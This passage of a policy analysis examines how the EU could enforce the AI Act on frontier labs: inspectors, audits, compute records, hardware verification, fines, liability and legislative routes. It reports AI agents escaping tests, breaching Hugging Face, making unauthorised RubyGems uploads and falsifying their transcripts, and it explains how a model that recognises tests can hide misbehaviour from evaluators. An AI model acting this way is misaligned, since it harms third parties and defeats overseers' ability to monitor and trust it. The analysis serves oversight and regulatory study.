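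Staffing may explain some of the delay. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, about one for each provider that received a request in August. The nonprofit Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The figures are not quite comparable, because the 160 would include people who do not evaluate models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributed earlier shortages to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent every member state. The Commission can ease the burden by appointing outside experts to run evaluations, but someone in the Office still has to understand and defend their findings.

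European authorities have also had trouble getting companies to cooperate. In March 2026, before the powers took effect, an AI Office official said that larger providers hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

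### What providers declare about themselves

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, the body of member states' leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also point to a deeper weakness in the Act, whose most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. According to Uuk, they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example on compute use and evaluation results.

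This weakness affects nearly every step. A provider estimates its own training compute, which determines whether the heavier duties apply to it. It then chooses most of its tests, runs them, sets the level of risk it will accept and reports the results to the AI Office. If the Office has doubts and demands more information, it gets more documents from the same company. Fines for misleading answers discourage lying, but they do little to prevent honest mistakes or tests that nobody tried hard to make difficult.

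Many of the declarations are also matters of judgment. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) shows this with OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused tasks meant to measure dangerous abilities, which left it unclear whether it could have done them. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, a cautious choice that another company might not make. OpenAI also acknowledged in the report that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it anyway because it regarded the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

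Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers must make such choices. Each provider would record what it decided at each point and why, so that the Office could compare companies and question the outliers. This would require few resources and fit easily into the next revision of the Code. However, the Office could not tell from these records whether a reported test result was true. To check, it would need the model, the test and enough computing power to run the test again.

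### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Hungary has proposed the most direct remedy, a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, in an informal discussion paper published in October 2026. The experts would join a company's work during development and testing, assess the risks, and slow or stop the development of any model they considered too dangerous. Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December, according to Bede (2026). He noted that Amodei had made similar suggestions about outside experts, but argued that government action has to replace companies' voluntary promises.

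On-site inspectors could check most of the daily duties directly. They could look up an agent's permissions, watch a shutdown drill, read an incident log on the day someone writes it, and ask an engineer what a puzzling entry means. An inspector with access to OpenAI's internal incident reports in May might have told the AI Office about the RubyGems uploads months before outside researchers did, but only if OpenAI's own staff had noticed them. Inspectors cannot find behaviour that the company's monitors miss, and they will not see work that the company moves to a contractor or another site.

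On-site inspectors are also expensive. A week has 168 hours, so it takes about five people to fill one post around the clock, allowing for holidays and illness. Two inspectors on duty at all times in each of five companies would need about 50 people, more than the AI Office's whole evaluation unit. Since AI agents work through the night, daytime inspectors would have to rely on logs for most of what happened. A workable version would probably have a few inspectors at each company during office hours, with automatic alarms that call them in at other times.

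The power to stop development needs limits. An inspector who must phone Brussels before acting may be too late, but no single official should be able to halt a project indefinitely. The law could let inspectors stop work for 72 hours, after which it could resume unless the AI Office confirmed the decision. A mistaken stop would leave chips idle for three days and do little other harm. The Act currently provides for access to a model during an evaluation but gives nobody the right to stay in a laboratory, so the Hungarian plan would need new legislation or the companies' consent.

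### Independent audits

Audits cost less than keeping inspectors on site permanently. The auditor visits once or twice a year, compares the company's records with what its staff and systems do, and reports any differences. Audits suit duties that leave records, such as restricting access, keeping a register of model weights or getting a named person to approve changes.

How much an audit finds depends on how many records the auditor checks. If a company has broken the rules $n$ times and the auditor examines a random share $p$ of all records, the chance of finding at least one breach is about

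$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

Suppose agents made 100,000 changes to training code in a year, 50 of them without approval. An auditor who checks 1,000 changes has a 39% chance of finding at least one of the 50. Checking 5,000 raises the chance to 92%. If only one change was unapproved, checking 5,000 would find it just 5% of the time. Audits are good at exposing careless companies, but they are likely to miss the single event that might matter most. They also depend on complete records, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified their transcripts.

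Redaction is another limit, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. A law could require the auditor to send the full report to the AI Office and let the company redact only the public version.

### Compute records from data centres

Thresholds and caps on compute need a check that does not depend on the developer's word. The company that runs the data centre often has one, because it knows how many chips each customer used and for how long. Suppose a developer declares a training run of $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just under the Act's threshold, and the data centre's records show that it used 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days. On the Commission's standard assumptions the chips could have performed

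$$10^4 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.5 \times (2.59 \times 10^6) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, about 40% more than the developer declared. This does not prove that the declaration was false. The developer might have spent the difference on failed experiments or safety tests, which the Commission does not count, or the chips might have run less efficiently than assumed. But it gives the Office a specific question to ask, and the logs of individual jobs should answer it.

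Records from declared data centres are useful for detecting large undeclared runs, but much less useful for determining what the chips were doing, since training, serving customers and running research agents all use the same hardware. Distillation can produce a capable model from a run too small to attract attention. A developer could also divide a run among several suppliers, so someone would have to add up the totals. The records also don't cover secret data centres.

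The present law gives the AI Office little help with this. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand information from the provider of a model, but the provider may have rented its chips from another company. An extension of the Act should require operators of large data centres to keep records of large computing jobs and give them to the Office on request. Developers that own their data centres would again be checking themselves, so the Office would need supporting evidence for them, such as electricity bills and records of chip purchases.

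### Verification built into chips

In principle, the chips themselves could produce records that their owner cannot alter. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. It might, for example, certify how much computation went into a training run, or refuse to work without a valid licence. An attempt to open the enclosure would disable the chip. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also sees tamper-protected chips as a way to oversee compute.

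The parts are at very different stages of development. Secure processors and software already exist, including open-source projects such as OpenTitan and seL4, and engineers could probably adapt them. But companies designed most commercial security features for lower stakes and under pressure to ship quickly, so these features might not withstand an attack by a determined government. Aarne and Petrie consider the physical enclosure the hardest part, because tamper protection is a less mature science than cryptography and existing products may not be good enough. They expect that a basic version could be scaled up relatively quickly but that high assurance would take longer. The EU could therefore reasonably fund the technology, but a law passed in 2027 could not depend on it.

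Countries would also have to trust the design. The US National Security Agency has been suspected of deliberately weakening two encryption standards. A hidden flaw in a licensing feature could let one country switch off another's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor, and that every device should contain both and lock if the two processors disagree. In their illustrative example, this raises the overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

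The factories would need inspectors too. One suggested check is to test a random one in every 1,000 finished devices very thoroughly. By the same formula as for audits, this would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised chips 63% of the time. It would catch a batch of 100 only about 10% of the time, and raising that to 95% would mean testing about 3% of all devices. Sampling is therefore fairly good protection against someone who wants a large secret cluster, but almost none against someone who wants to steal a model, which may require compromising only one device.

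Chips already in use lack the new processor, so authorities would have to register them and watch for stockpiles. If the world's computing power doubled every year and nobody retired any chips, those made before the requirement would still provide half of the total after one year and an eighth after three. Even perfect hardware could verify only what computation took place, such as whether a training run stayed under a cap, and not whether the resulting model would obey its operators.

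### Models that recognise a test

To judge the model itself, evaluators have to test it, and a model may behave better when it can tell that it is in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $m$ of real situations, recognises a share $q$ of tests and always behaves well in those. Evaluators will then observe a misbehaviour rate of only

$$m_{\text{observed}} = (1-q)\,m$$

A thousand tests without a failure would normally suggest, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.3%. If the model recognises nine in ten of the tests and behaves well in those, the same result is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. Evaluators do not know what share of the tests the model recognises, so they cannot simply correct for it, and running more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

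Evaluators could make their tests more realistic, and so more useful, by replaying real tasks from the company's internal use and adding an opportunity to misbehave, such as a password left in a file. They would need the company's logs to do this well, which is another reason to give them the access that employees have. The right to inspect and change a model's state may be even more valuable. If researchers can find the internal signals that show a model has recognised a test, they can try to suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes. Nobody can yet be sure of finding all such signals, so continued good behaviour would be encouraging but not conclusive.

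Keeping the tests secret also matters, because a developer that knows them might train its model to pass them, perhaps unintentionally. The Commission's right to have logs switched off helps with this. But no test fully reproduces months of real work, so regulators should treat records of actual use, sampled at random and without notice, as at least as important as testing before release.

### The costs of access

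Every additional person or computer with access to a model's weights gives thieves another target. The implementing regulation requires outside experts to keep what they learn confidential and to maintain "appropriate" security, but it sets no minimum standard. Thieves could therefore find it easiest to steal a model from an evaluator at a small organisation, even if the developer guards it against foreign governments. Testing on the developer's own computers avoids extra copies but lets the developer see more of the test.

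Switching off the developer's logs could remove evidence that a model had started to escape, and the Hugging Face breach began in a test. The Commission should therefore keep its own complete record of each evaluation and contain the model at least as strictly as the developer does. The regulation allows this, because it permits the Commission to remove logging only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

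An evaluator who has access only by invitation also has a reason not to annoy the developer. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, as Martino Lena recounts, and a few days later Amodei committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but an inspector should not have to rely on that. Compulsory access under Article 92 removes this problem for the AI Office, provided the Office is willing to use it.

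Evaluators' financial and career ties to AI companies are harder to avoid. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, under the regulation it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify anyone, which is probably unavoidable because many of the best evaluators have worked with the companies. A better safeguard would be for companies to pay a fee to the AI Office, which would choose and pay the evaluator. Resident inspectors could also move to a different company every year or so, before they come to see one company's habits as normal.

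The regulation requires experts to stay independent only until their appointment ends, so an expert could evaluate a model and join its developer a few months later. A one-year ban on such moves would make experts' judgment easier to trust. It would also make the work less attractive to people who could earn far more at the companies, and the Office already has trouble hiring.

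## Fines, market exclusion and liability

An inspector's findings matter only if the company expects them to have consequences. The Act gives the Commission two main sanctions against providers of general-purpose models: it can fine them and, under Article 93, have their models restricted or removed from the EU market.

### What Article 101 allows

The maximum fine under the EU AI Act is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules on models, failed to supply information or supplied misleading information, ignored a measure requested under Article 93, or denied access for an evaluation. It does not have to show that anyone suffered harm, so it could fine a company for a reckless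 test that caused none.

The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* interprets "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group, so the maximum fine for a Google model would depend on the revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet. The cap is weakest against a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. A company that raised €5 billion to build models for its own research, and had almost no revenue, would risk a fine of at most €15 million, or 0.3% of the money it raised.

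The European Commission's procedure for fining providers is slow, but it leaves a fairly long time to act on breaches discovered late. Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under its procedural regulation, the Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, so it could still act if an employee revealed a hidden breach four years later. Each investigative step, even a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court.

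The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, after both of that year's breakouts, the RubyGems uploads in May and the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct that ended before then. The Commission could much more easily punish a failure that continued past that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment or a report that OpenAI still owed.

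### Why removal misses an internal model

Removing a model from the market cuts off its customers and the revenue they bring its developer, so it has little effect on a model that was never for sale. The developer still has the weights on its servers and can continue using agents that run on the model to design the next one.

A new law could put more pressure on a developer by letting the AI Office restrict the developer's other models until the internal one was under control. This might cost a company with large European sales more than any fine. But it would also deprive hospitals and businesses of products unrelated to the problem, so the law should require the AI Office to give the developer a warning and a short deadline first.

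### The arithmetic of deterrence

In the standard economic account of punishment, which goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), a penalty deters a breach only if

$$qF > G$$

where $q$ is the chance that the authority detects and proves the breach, $F$ is the penalty and $G$ is what the company gains.

A hypothetical company with a turnover of €30 billion faces a maximum fine of €900 million. If it has a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine is €180 million. If skipping its containment tests would bring its next model to market two months early, and each month is worth €300 million, the company would gain €600 million and still profit after subtracting the expected fine.

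The table compares other penalties for the same company. The daily penalty is 5% of average daily turnover, the maximum under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The 7% cap is the AI Act's existing cap for banned practices, as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* shows.

| Penalty | Cost if caught | Expected cost at 20% detection | Detection chance needed to outweigh €600 million |
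|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 3% of turnover | €900 million | €180 million | 67% |
| Fine of 7% of turnover | €2.1 billion | €420 million | 29% |
| Daily penalty for 90 days | €370 million | €74 million | None is high enough |
| Six-month suspension of training | €1.8 billion | €360 million | 33% |
| 7% fine and six-month suspension | €3.9 billion | €780 million | 15% |

These are maximum penalties. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so the usual fine would be lower, and the chance of detection would have to be higher to deter a breach.

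**Daily penalties** are useful once a breach has been found, because a company that refuses to admit evaluators or switch off an agent loses about €4.1 million for each day it refuses. They do little about undiscovered breaches. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", but neither it nor the procedural regulation sets a rate or clearly creates a power to impose them. Legislators should express the rate as a percentage. A US bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September would allow up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). That comes to about $91 million a year for one violation, which the company in the example could treat as a running cost.

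**Suspension of training** takes away the time a company gained by breaking the rules. By the same formula, a company that gains two months and has a 20% chance of being caught must expect a suspension of more than ten months to be deterred. Unlike a fine, a suspension also stops the dangerous work during the legal dispute.

The chance of detection may be well below 20%. OpenAI admitted to California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to the state's November complaint against the company (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). OpenAI also says it learned of the Hugging Face attack days later, from Hugging Face.

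Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 40% would double the expected cost of every penalty in the table, without requiring a court to approve an enormous fine. One way to raise it is to reduce fines for companies that report their own breaches. A company that expects to lose $qF$ by staying silent will report a breach only if the fine after reporting is lower than that, or below €180 million in the example. EU competition law has long used this principle by granting immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of commitments under the Code, but it doesn't guarantee a discount for reporting. A published discount, with a heavier fine for concealment, might have changed OpenAI's decision about RubyGems.

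All of this assumes that companies weigh fines against financial gains. An executive who believes that the first company to build superintelligence will dominate the world economy may put $G$ in the trillions. No realistic fine would deter that company, so the law has to stop the work itself.

### Suing over a model in testing

Civil liability allows victims, as well as regulators, to act as enforcers. Victims have their own reasons to find out what happened, and they receive any damages they win, whereas fines go to the public budget.

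Under fault liability, the victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the developer caused the harm. The difference is large for a technology with poorly understood safeguards. Suppose the best known precautions still leave a 1% chance each year of €10 billion in damage. Under fault liability, a developer that takes those precautions pays nothing for the remaining risk. Under strict liability, it faces an expected cost of €100 million a year, which gives it a reason to run fewer dangerous experiments as well as to run each one carefully.

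Two lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach will test how far existing American law covers what happens inside AI labs. A nonprofit law group sued OpenAI on 29 September, arguing that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Its complaint relies on California's computer crime law and a section of the state's Civil Code that took effect in January. That section bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

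California's suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory faces. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if each of 80 losses of control were one violation, and $25 billion if each of ten million misled users were one.

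Neither suit depends on whether OpenAI had put the models on sale. That gives this old, general law an advantage over the AI Act, although no court has yet accepted the claims.

### Proving the cause

In most lawsuits over a loss of control, causation would be the hardest thing to prove. The evidence is on the developer's servers, and the agents may have falsified it. Kierans and colleagues point out that courts already struggle to tell a doctor's mistake from a software fault, even though a person supervises medical software and its purpose is clear. Agents that act alone across many networks will be harder to trace, especially if several companies have lost control of agents.

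The usual standard of proof makes this worse. If the evidence gives a 40% chance that a company's agents caused an outage, a court that requires causation to be more likely than not will award nothing. Over ten such outages, the company would have caused about four and paid for none.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help claimants prove fault, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. The directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability but let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless the company proved otherwise. The directive's scope would have needed widening to cover loss of control, because a frontier model in a laboratory is not a high-risk system under the AI Act. A revived version could apply the same presumption to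 any developer of a systemic-risk model whose logs are missing or altered, which would give developers a financial reason to keep logs that their AI agents cannot edit.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's main strict-liability law for AI is now the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 and, unlike its 1985 predecessor, expressly counts software as a product. A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can presume a defect or the link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

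The Directive compensates only natural persons. If an escaped agent disabled a hospital's computers and a patient was injured as a result, the patient could claim, but the hospital could not claim for its own losses. Hugging Face could not claim for its losses either. Companies have to rely on contracts and on national liability law, which usually requires fault.

For unreleased models, coverage again depends on where the model is used. DataGuidance quotes a definition of "manufacturer" that includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use". An agent that a developer's staff use in Dublin might therefore be covered, because the developer has put it into service in the EU, but an agent used only in California would not be, even if it escaped and injured someone in Dublin.

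One of the manufacturer's defences also fits escapes badly. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. That is reasonable when a thief takes a machine from a factory, but when a model breaks out of a badly sealed test, it would let the developer use its own failure as a defence. An amendment could deny the defence to anyone whose containment failed, much as California denies the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

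Developers may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Since researchers still understand little of what happens inside a large model, this defence could cover many of the most serious failures. Legislators should remove it for systemic-risk models, because a company that chose to train a model it did not understand is better placed to bear the risk of undiscovered defects than the people it injures.

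### Harm that nobody can pay for

A company can pay damages only up to the value of its assets. If a disaster has probability $p$ and costs $L$, but the company owns only $A$, its expected liability is

$$p \times \min(L, A)$$

Suppose a company worth €50 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing a €500 billion disaster. The expected harm is €500 million, but the company expects to pay only €50 million because it can't lose more than it is worth. Spending €200 million to remove the risk would therefore leave its shareholders worse off, even though society as a whole would benefit.

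Stix and colleagues collected 12 detailed scenarios, and even the least costly, at about $30 billion, would bankrupt most developers. Four of the scenarios end in human extinction, which would leave no claimant, defendant or court, so liability could have an effect only through what companies had already done for other reasons.

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay part of the cost of an accident in advance. A developer required to hold €10 billion of cover for an event with a 1% annual chance would pay a premium of at least €100 million a year. Safeguards that halved the risk would save it €50 million a year. Insurers would also want to inspect the laboratory and could refuse to cover an agent with open internet access, giving the developer another reason to restrict the agent.

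Nuclear power offers a precedent. Most European operators are liable without fault under the Paris Convention, and those under its current rules must hold at least €700 million in cover. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar cap for AI developers that obtain a safety certificate, partly because predictable liability would encourage developers to seek one. They acknowledge that a cap does not limit the harm itself. A cap would also formally relieve developers of responsibility for the largest disasters. This is easier to defend for reactors than for AI companies, because only reactors currently need a licence.

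The American nuclear scheme provides about $16 billion per accident, roughly half the cost of the cheapest of the 12 scenarios. Insurers have decades of experience with reactors and almost none with escaped models, so they would probably offer less cover or charge very high premiums. An insurer has no financial reason to care about damage above its policy limit. Insurance could therefore work quite well for moderate accidents but would add little protection against the worst ones.

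**Punitive damages for near misses** address the part that nobody can insure. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed them in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a modest accident through conduct that could have ended in catastrophe, the court would add an amount that reflects the catastrophe that did not happen. If $p_a$ is the chance of the modest accident, $p_c$ the chance of the catastrophe and $L_c$ its cost, the additional damages per accident would be

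$$D = \frac{p_c L_c}{p_a}$$

Suppose a year of careless testing has a 10% chance of causing a €10 million break-in and a one in 10,000 chance of causing a €1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is €100 million, but only the break-in can lead to a payment. For the developer to bear that expected cost, it must therefore pay an extra €1 billion for each break-in.

This is the most direct answer to the problem that no court may be left after a catastrophe, because the payment is ordered beforehand. Its weakness is that nobody can measure $p_c$. If the true chance were one in a thousand, the right figure would be €10 billion, and if it were one in 100,000, it would be €100 million. Two honest judges could easily set figures that differ by a factor of a hundred. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional,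 and in this example they are a hundred times as large. The method also fails if the catastrophe comes without an earlier accident, which might happen with a model capable enough to hide its intentions.

Most European legal systems reject punitive damages in any case. The EU could achieve much the same effect with fines, since the Commission does not need to prove damage and can already take the gravity of a breach into account. The 3% cap would limit these fines. For the company in the earlier example, the cap is just below the €1 billion that Weil's formula gives. A large penalty for every near miss would also tempt developers to hide near misses, so it would have to come with the discount for prompt reporting.

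### Managers' own liability

Shareholders pay a company's fine. A founder who owns 2% bears about €18 million of a €900 million fine, and a salaried executive with no shares may bear nothing. If the breach succeeds, both may become famous and very rich. Personal liability gives them more to lose from a breach, even if their company could afford any fine.

The EU already has a model in NIS2, its 2022 directive on cybersecurity in important sectors. Directors must approve and oversee their company's security measures, and member states must ensure that directors can be held liable if the company breaks the rules on those measures. If one of the most important companies ignores an order and misses a final deadline, the authority can seek a temporary ban on its chief executive from managing the company until it complies. An AI law could copy these provisions almost word for word, replacing the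 security measures with the safety case.

Under British banking law, a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years if they knew of the risk and their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. This is a poor model for loss of control because the offence requires the disaster to happen. The Online Safety Act, Britain's law on internet platforms, offers a more suitable model. Under that law, senior managers can commit an offence if their company fails to give the regulator information it demands. For AI, the equivalent crimes would be starting a covered training run without permission, deceiving an inspector, or ordering staff to disable an agent's logs, none of which would require the model to have done any harm.

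Prison should be limited to deliberate or reckless conduct of this kind. Prosecutors must prove a crime to a higher standard than a regulator needs for a fine, and a vague offence would mostly frighten honest engineers. Personal liability can also encourage managers to avoid learning about problems, which Kierans and colleagues call "strategic overlooking" in the nuclear industry. A law could reduce this by requiring one named executive to sign each safety case and confirm having read the failed tests as well as the successful ones. That executive would need the power to stop a run, or the company might give the job to a junior compliance officer and let that person take the blame.

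### Sanctions that can come before the harm

Any penalty deters companies to the extent that they fear it, but an authority can impose only some sanctions while there is still time to prevent a loss of control.

| Sanction | When an authority or court can first use it | Effect on an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of training or internal use | On evidence of a breach or danger | Stops the work |
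| Ban on a manager | When the company ignores an order | Removes the person who refuses to stop |
| Daily penalties | When a deadline passes | Make further delay expensive |
| Injunction | When harm threatens or continues | Can order safeguards or a halt |
| Fine or prosecution | After a breach, with or without harm | Punishes it, often years later |
| Removal from the market | After release, or just before it | Almost none |
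| Damages | After someone suffers harm | Compensate those who can prove the cause |

Compulsory insurance belongs to both periods, since the insurer sets conditions before the work starts and pays after the harm.

Sanctions imposed after the harm are useful against a Bounded loss of control, because a company that survives one disaster, or sees a competitor punished for one, has good reason to prevent the next. After a Strict loss of control there may be no next time, so a law has to rely on sanctions that stop work. The AI Act is weakest there because it contains no explicit power to suspend a training run or an internal deployment. A new law should create that power and make suspension orders bind the data centre operator too, who can cut off the computing power if the developer refuses to stop.

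## How the EU could enact such rules

A power to suspend training would need new legislation, but the EU could introduce some of the lighter rules without it. The table ranks the routes from lightest to heaviest under the Act as amended in July 2026.

| Route | Rules it could carry | Who must agree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | A broad reading of internal use, the research exclusions and serious incidents | The Commission alone | About three months for the 2025 guidelines |
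| Revised Code of Practice | Full risk assessment before internal use, shutdown drills, faster reporting | Each company decides whether to sign | About nine months for the first version |
| General validity for the Code | None; this route closed in July 2026 | – | – |
| "Common rules" by implementing act | The same duties as a revised Code, but binding on every provider | The Commission, after a vote by a committee of member states | Several months, once the AI Office has found the Code inadequate |
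| Delegated acts | A new compute threshold, new criteria for designation, fuller documentation | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months for objections, after drafting |
| Amendment of the Act | Coverage from pretraining, a power to suspend, a new ban | The Commission proposes; Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council agree | Eight months for the 2026 Omnibus |
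| Separate regulation | Licences, records from data centres, compulsory insurance | The same | More than three years for the AI Act itself |

Guidelines could adopt Pistillo's view that a company puts a system into service when its own staff start using it. They could also state that an agent built to improve commercial models is not solely for scientific research. But companies could reject both readings, and only the Court of Justice could settle the dispute.

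**A revised Code** could contain nearly all the daily duties proposed for laboratories, and under Article 56 the AI Office must already encourage reviews of the Code. The weakness of this option is that companies choose what to sign. Meta refused to sign the first Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If others rejected a stricter version, the AI Office would have to judge their alternative measures one by one.

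Until July 2026, the Commission could have dealt with this by giving the Code "general validity", which would probably have made it the only accepted way to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed that power on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and do not strictly need formal approval.

A similar power survives in Article 56 of the AI Act, as amended, which lets the Commission impose common rules for the duties in Article 55 if the AI Office considers the Code inadequate. The article's deadline of 2 August 2025 seems to apply only to a Code left unfinished by then. The Commission and the member states' AI Board judged the Code adequate in 2025, so they would have to reverse that judgment. The threat alone might be useful, since companies negotiating a revision would know that refusing to cooperate could bring binding rules.

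The Commission may adopt **delegated acts** until 2029, and this power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. Either institution can block an individual act, Parliament with a majority of all its members and the Council with a qualified majority. For general-purpose models, the power covers the compute threshold, the criteria for designation and the contents of technical documentation. It does not cover Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, or Article 55, which sets the heaviest duties. The Commission could therefore change which marketed models are subject to those duties, but not what the duties are or when they begin.

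### What the Omnibus shows about amendment

According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must check the Act's list of banned practices every year, report on the AI Office's powers by 2 August 2028, and report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029. The last report is due shortly after the next European elections, so a new Parliament and a new Commission would handle any resulting proposal. The Commission does not have to wait for these reports, because under Article 112 it must also propose amendments "if necessary", with no set date. Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal, but the Commission can refuse.

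The Omnibus shows how fast an amendment can pass. The Commission announced it on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right* (2026). Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, just over eight months after the Commission announced it.

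It mainly delayed the rules on high-risk AI. The rules for uses such as recruitment moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dates for general-purpose model duties did not change.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, the same rate as in the Digital Services Act. An internal research agent used in Dublin might well be such a system. But the Office can use these powers only to enforce duties that the Act imposes on systems, and few or none of those would apply to a research agent. A later amendment could extend the same powers to systemic-risk models, which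 would be easier than creating new ones.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the omnibus left the research exclusion in Article 2(8) unchanged. Negotiators had agreed the text five days before the RubyGems registry closed to new accounts, so keeping the exclusion was not a considered judgment on the breakouts of 2026. The wording of the new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent is more discouraging. Its preamble states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the underlying capabilities, whereas a ban on letting AI redesign frontier models unsupervised would have to restrict development itself.

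A licensing law would probably take longer than the eight months the Omnibus took. The European Commission skipped a full impact assessment for the Omnibus because it considered the changes technical. It could hardly call a licensing system technical. The AI Act took from April 2021 to August 2024 to go from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission proposed a licensing law in February 2027, the law would enter into force in autumn 2027 at the Omnibus's pace, or in mid-2030 at the Act's.

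Amending the Act also gives its opponents a chance to weaken it. Members who wanted to help European developers could propose a much higher compute threshold during the negotiations. A separate regulation would avoid this risk and suit rules for companies outside the Act's scope, such as data centre operators, but it would take longer and have to repeat many of the Act's definitions. A short amendment on scope, followed by a separate law on licensing, seems the best compromise.

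### A legal basis for rules on research

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. Like the Act, the Omnibus relies on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures for the internal market. Article 114 may not cover research on a model that nobody will sell.

The leading case is the first Tobacco Advertising judgment, C-376/98. In 1998 the EU banned almost all advertising and sponsorship by tobacco companies. Germany challenged the ban, and the Court of Justice annulled it in October 2000. The Court held that Article 114, then numbered differently, gives no general power to regulate the market. A law based on it must genuinely improve how the market works, by removing either obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. It may also aim to prevent future obstacles, but only if they are likely. A ban on tobacco advertisements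 in magazines could have met this test, because magazines cross borders and national rules differed, but a ban on advertising on café ashtrays and parasols could not, because it did nothing to help trade in those products.

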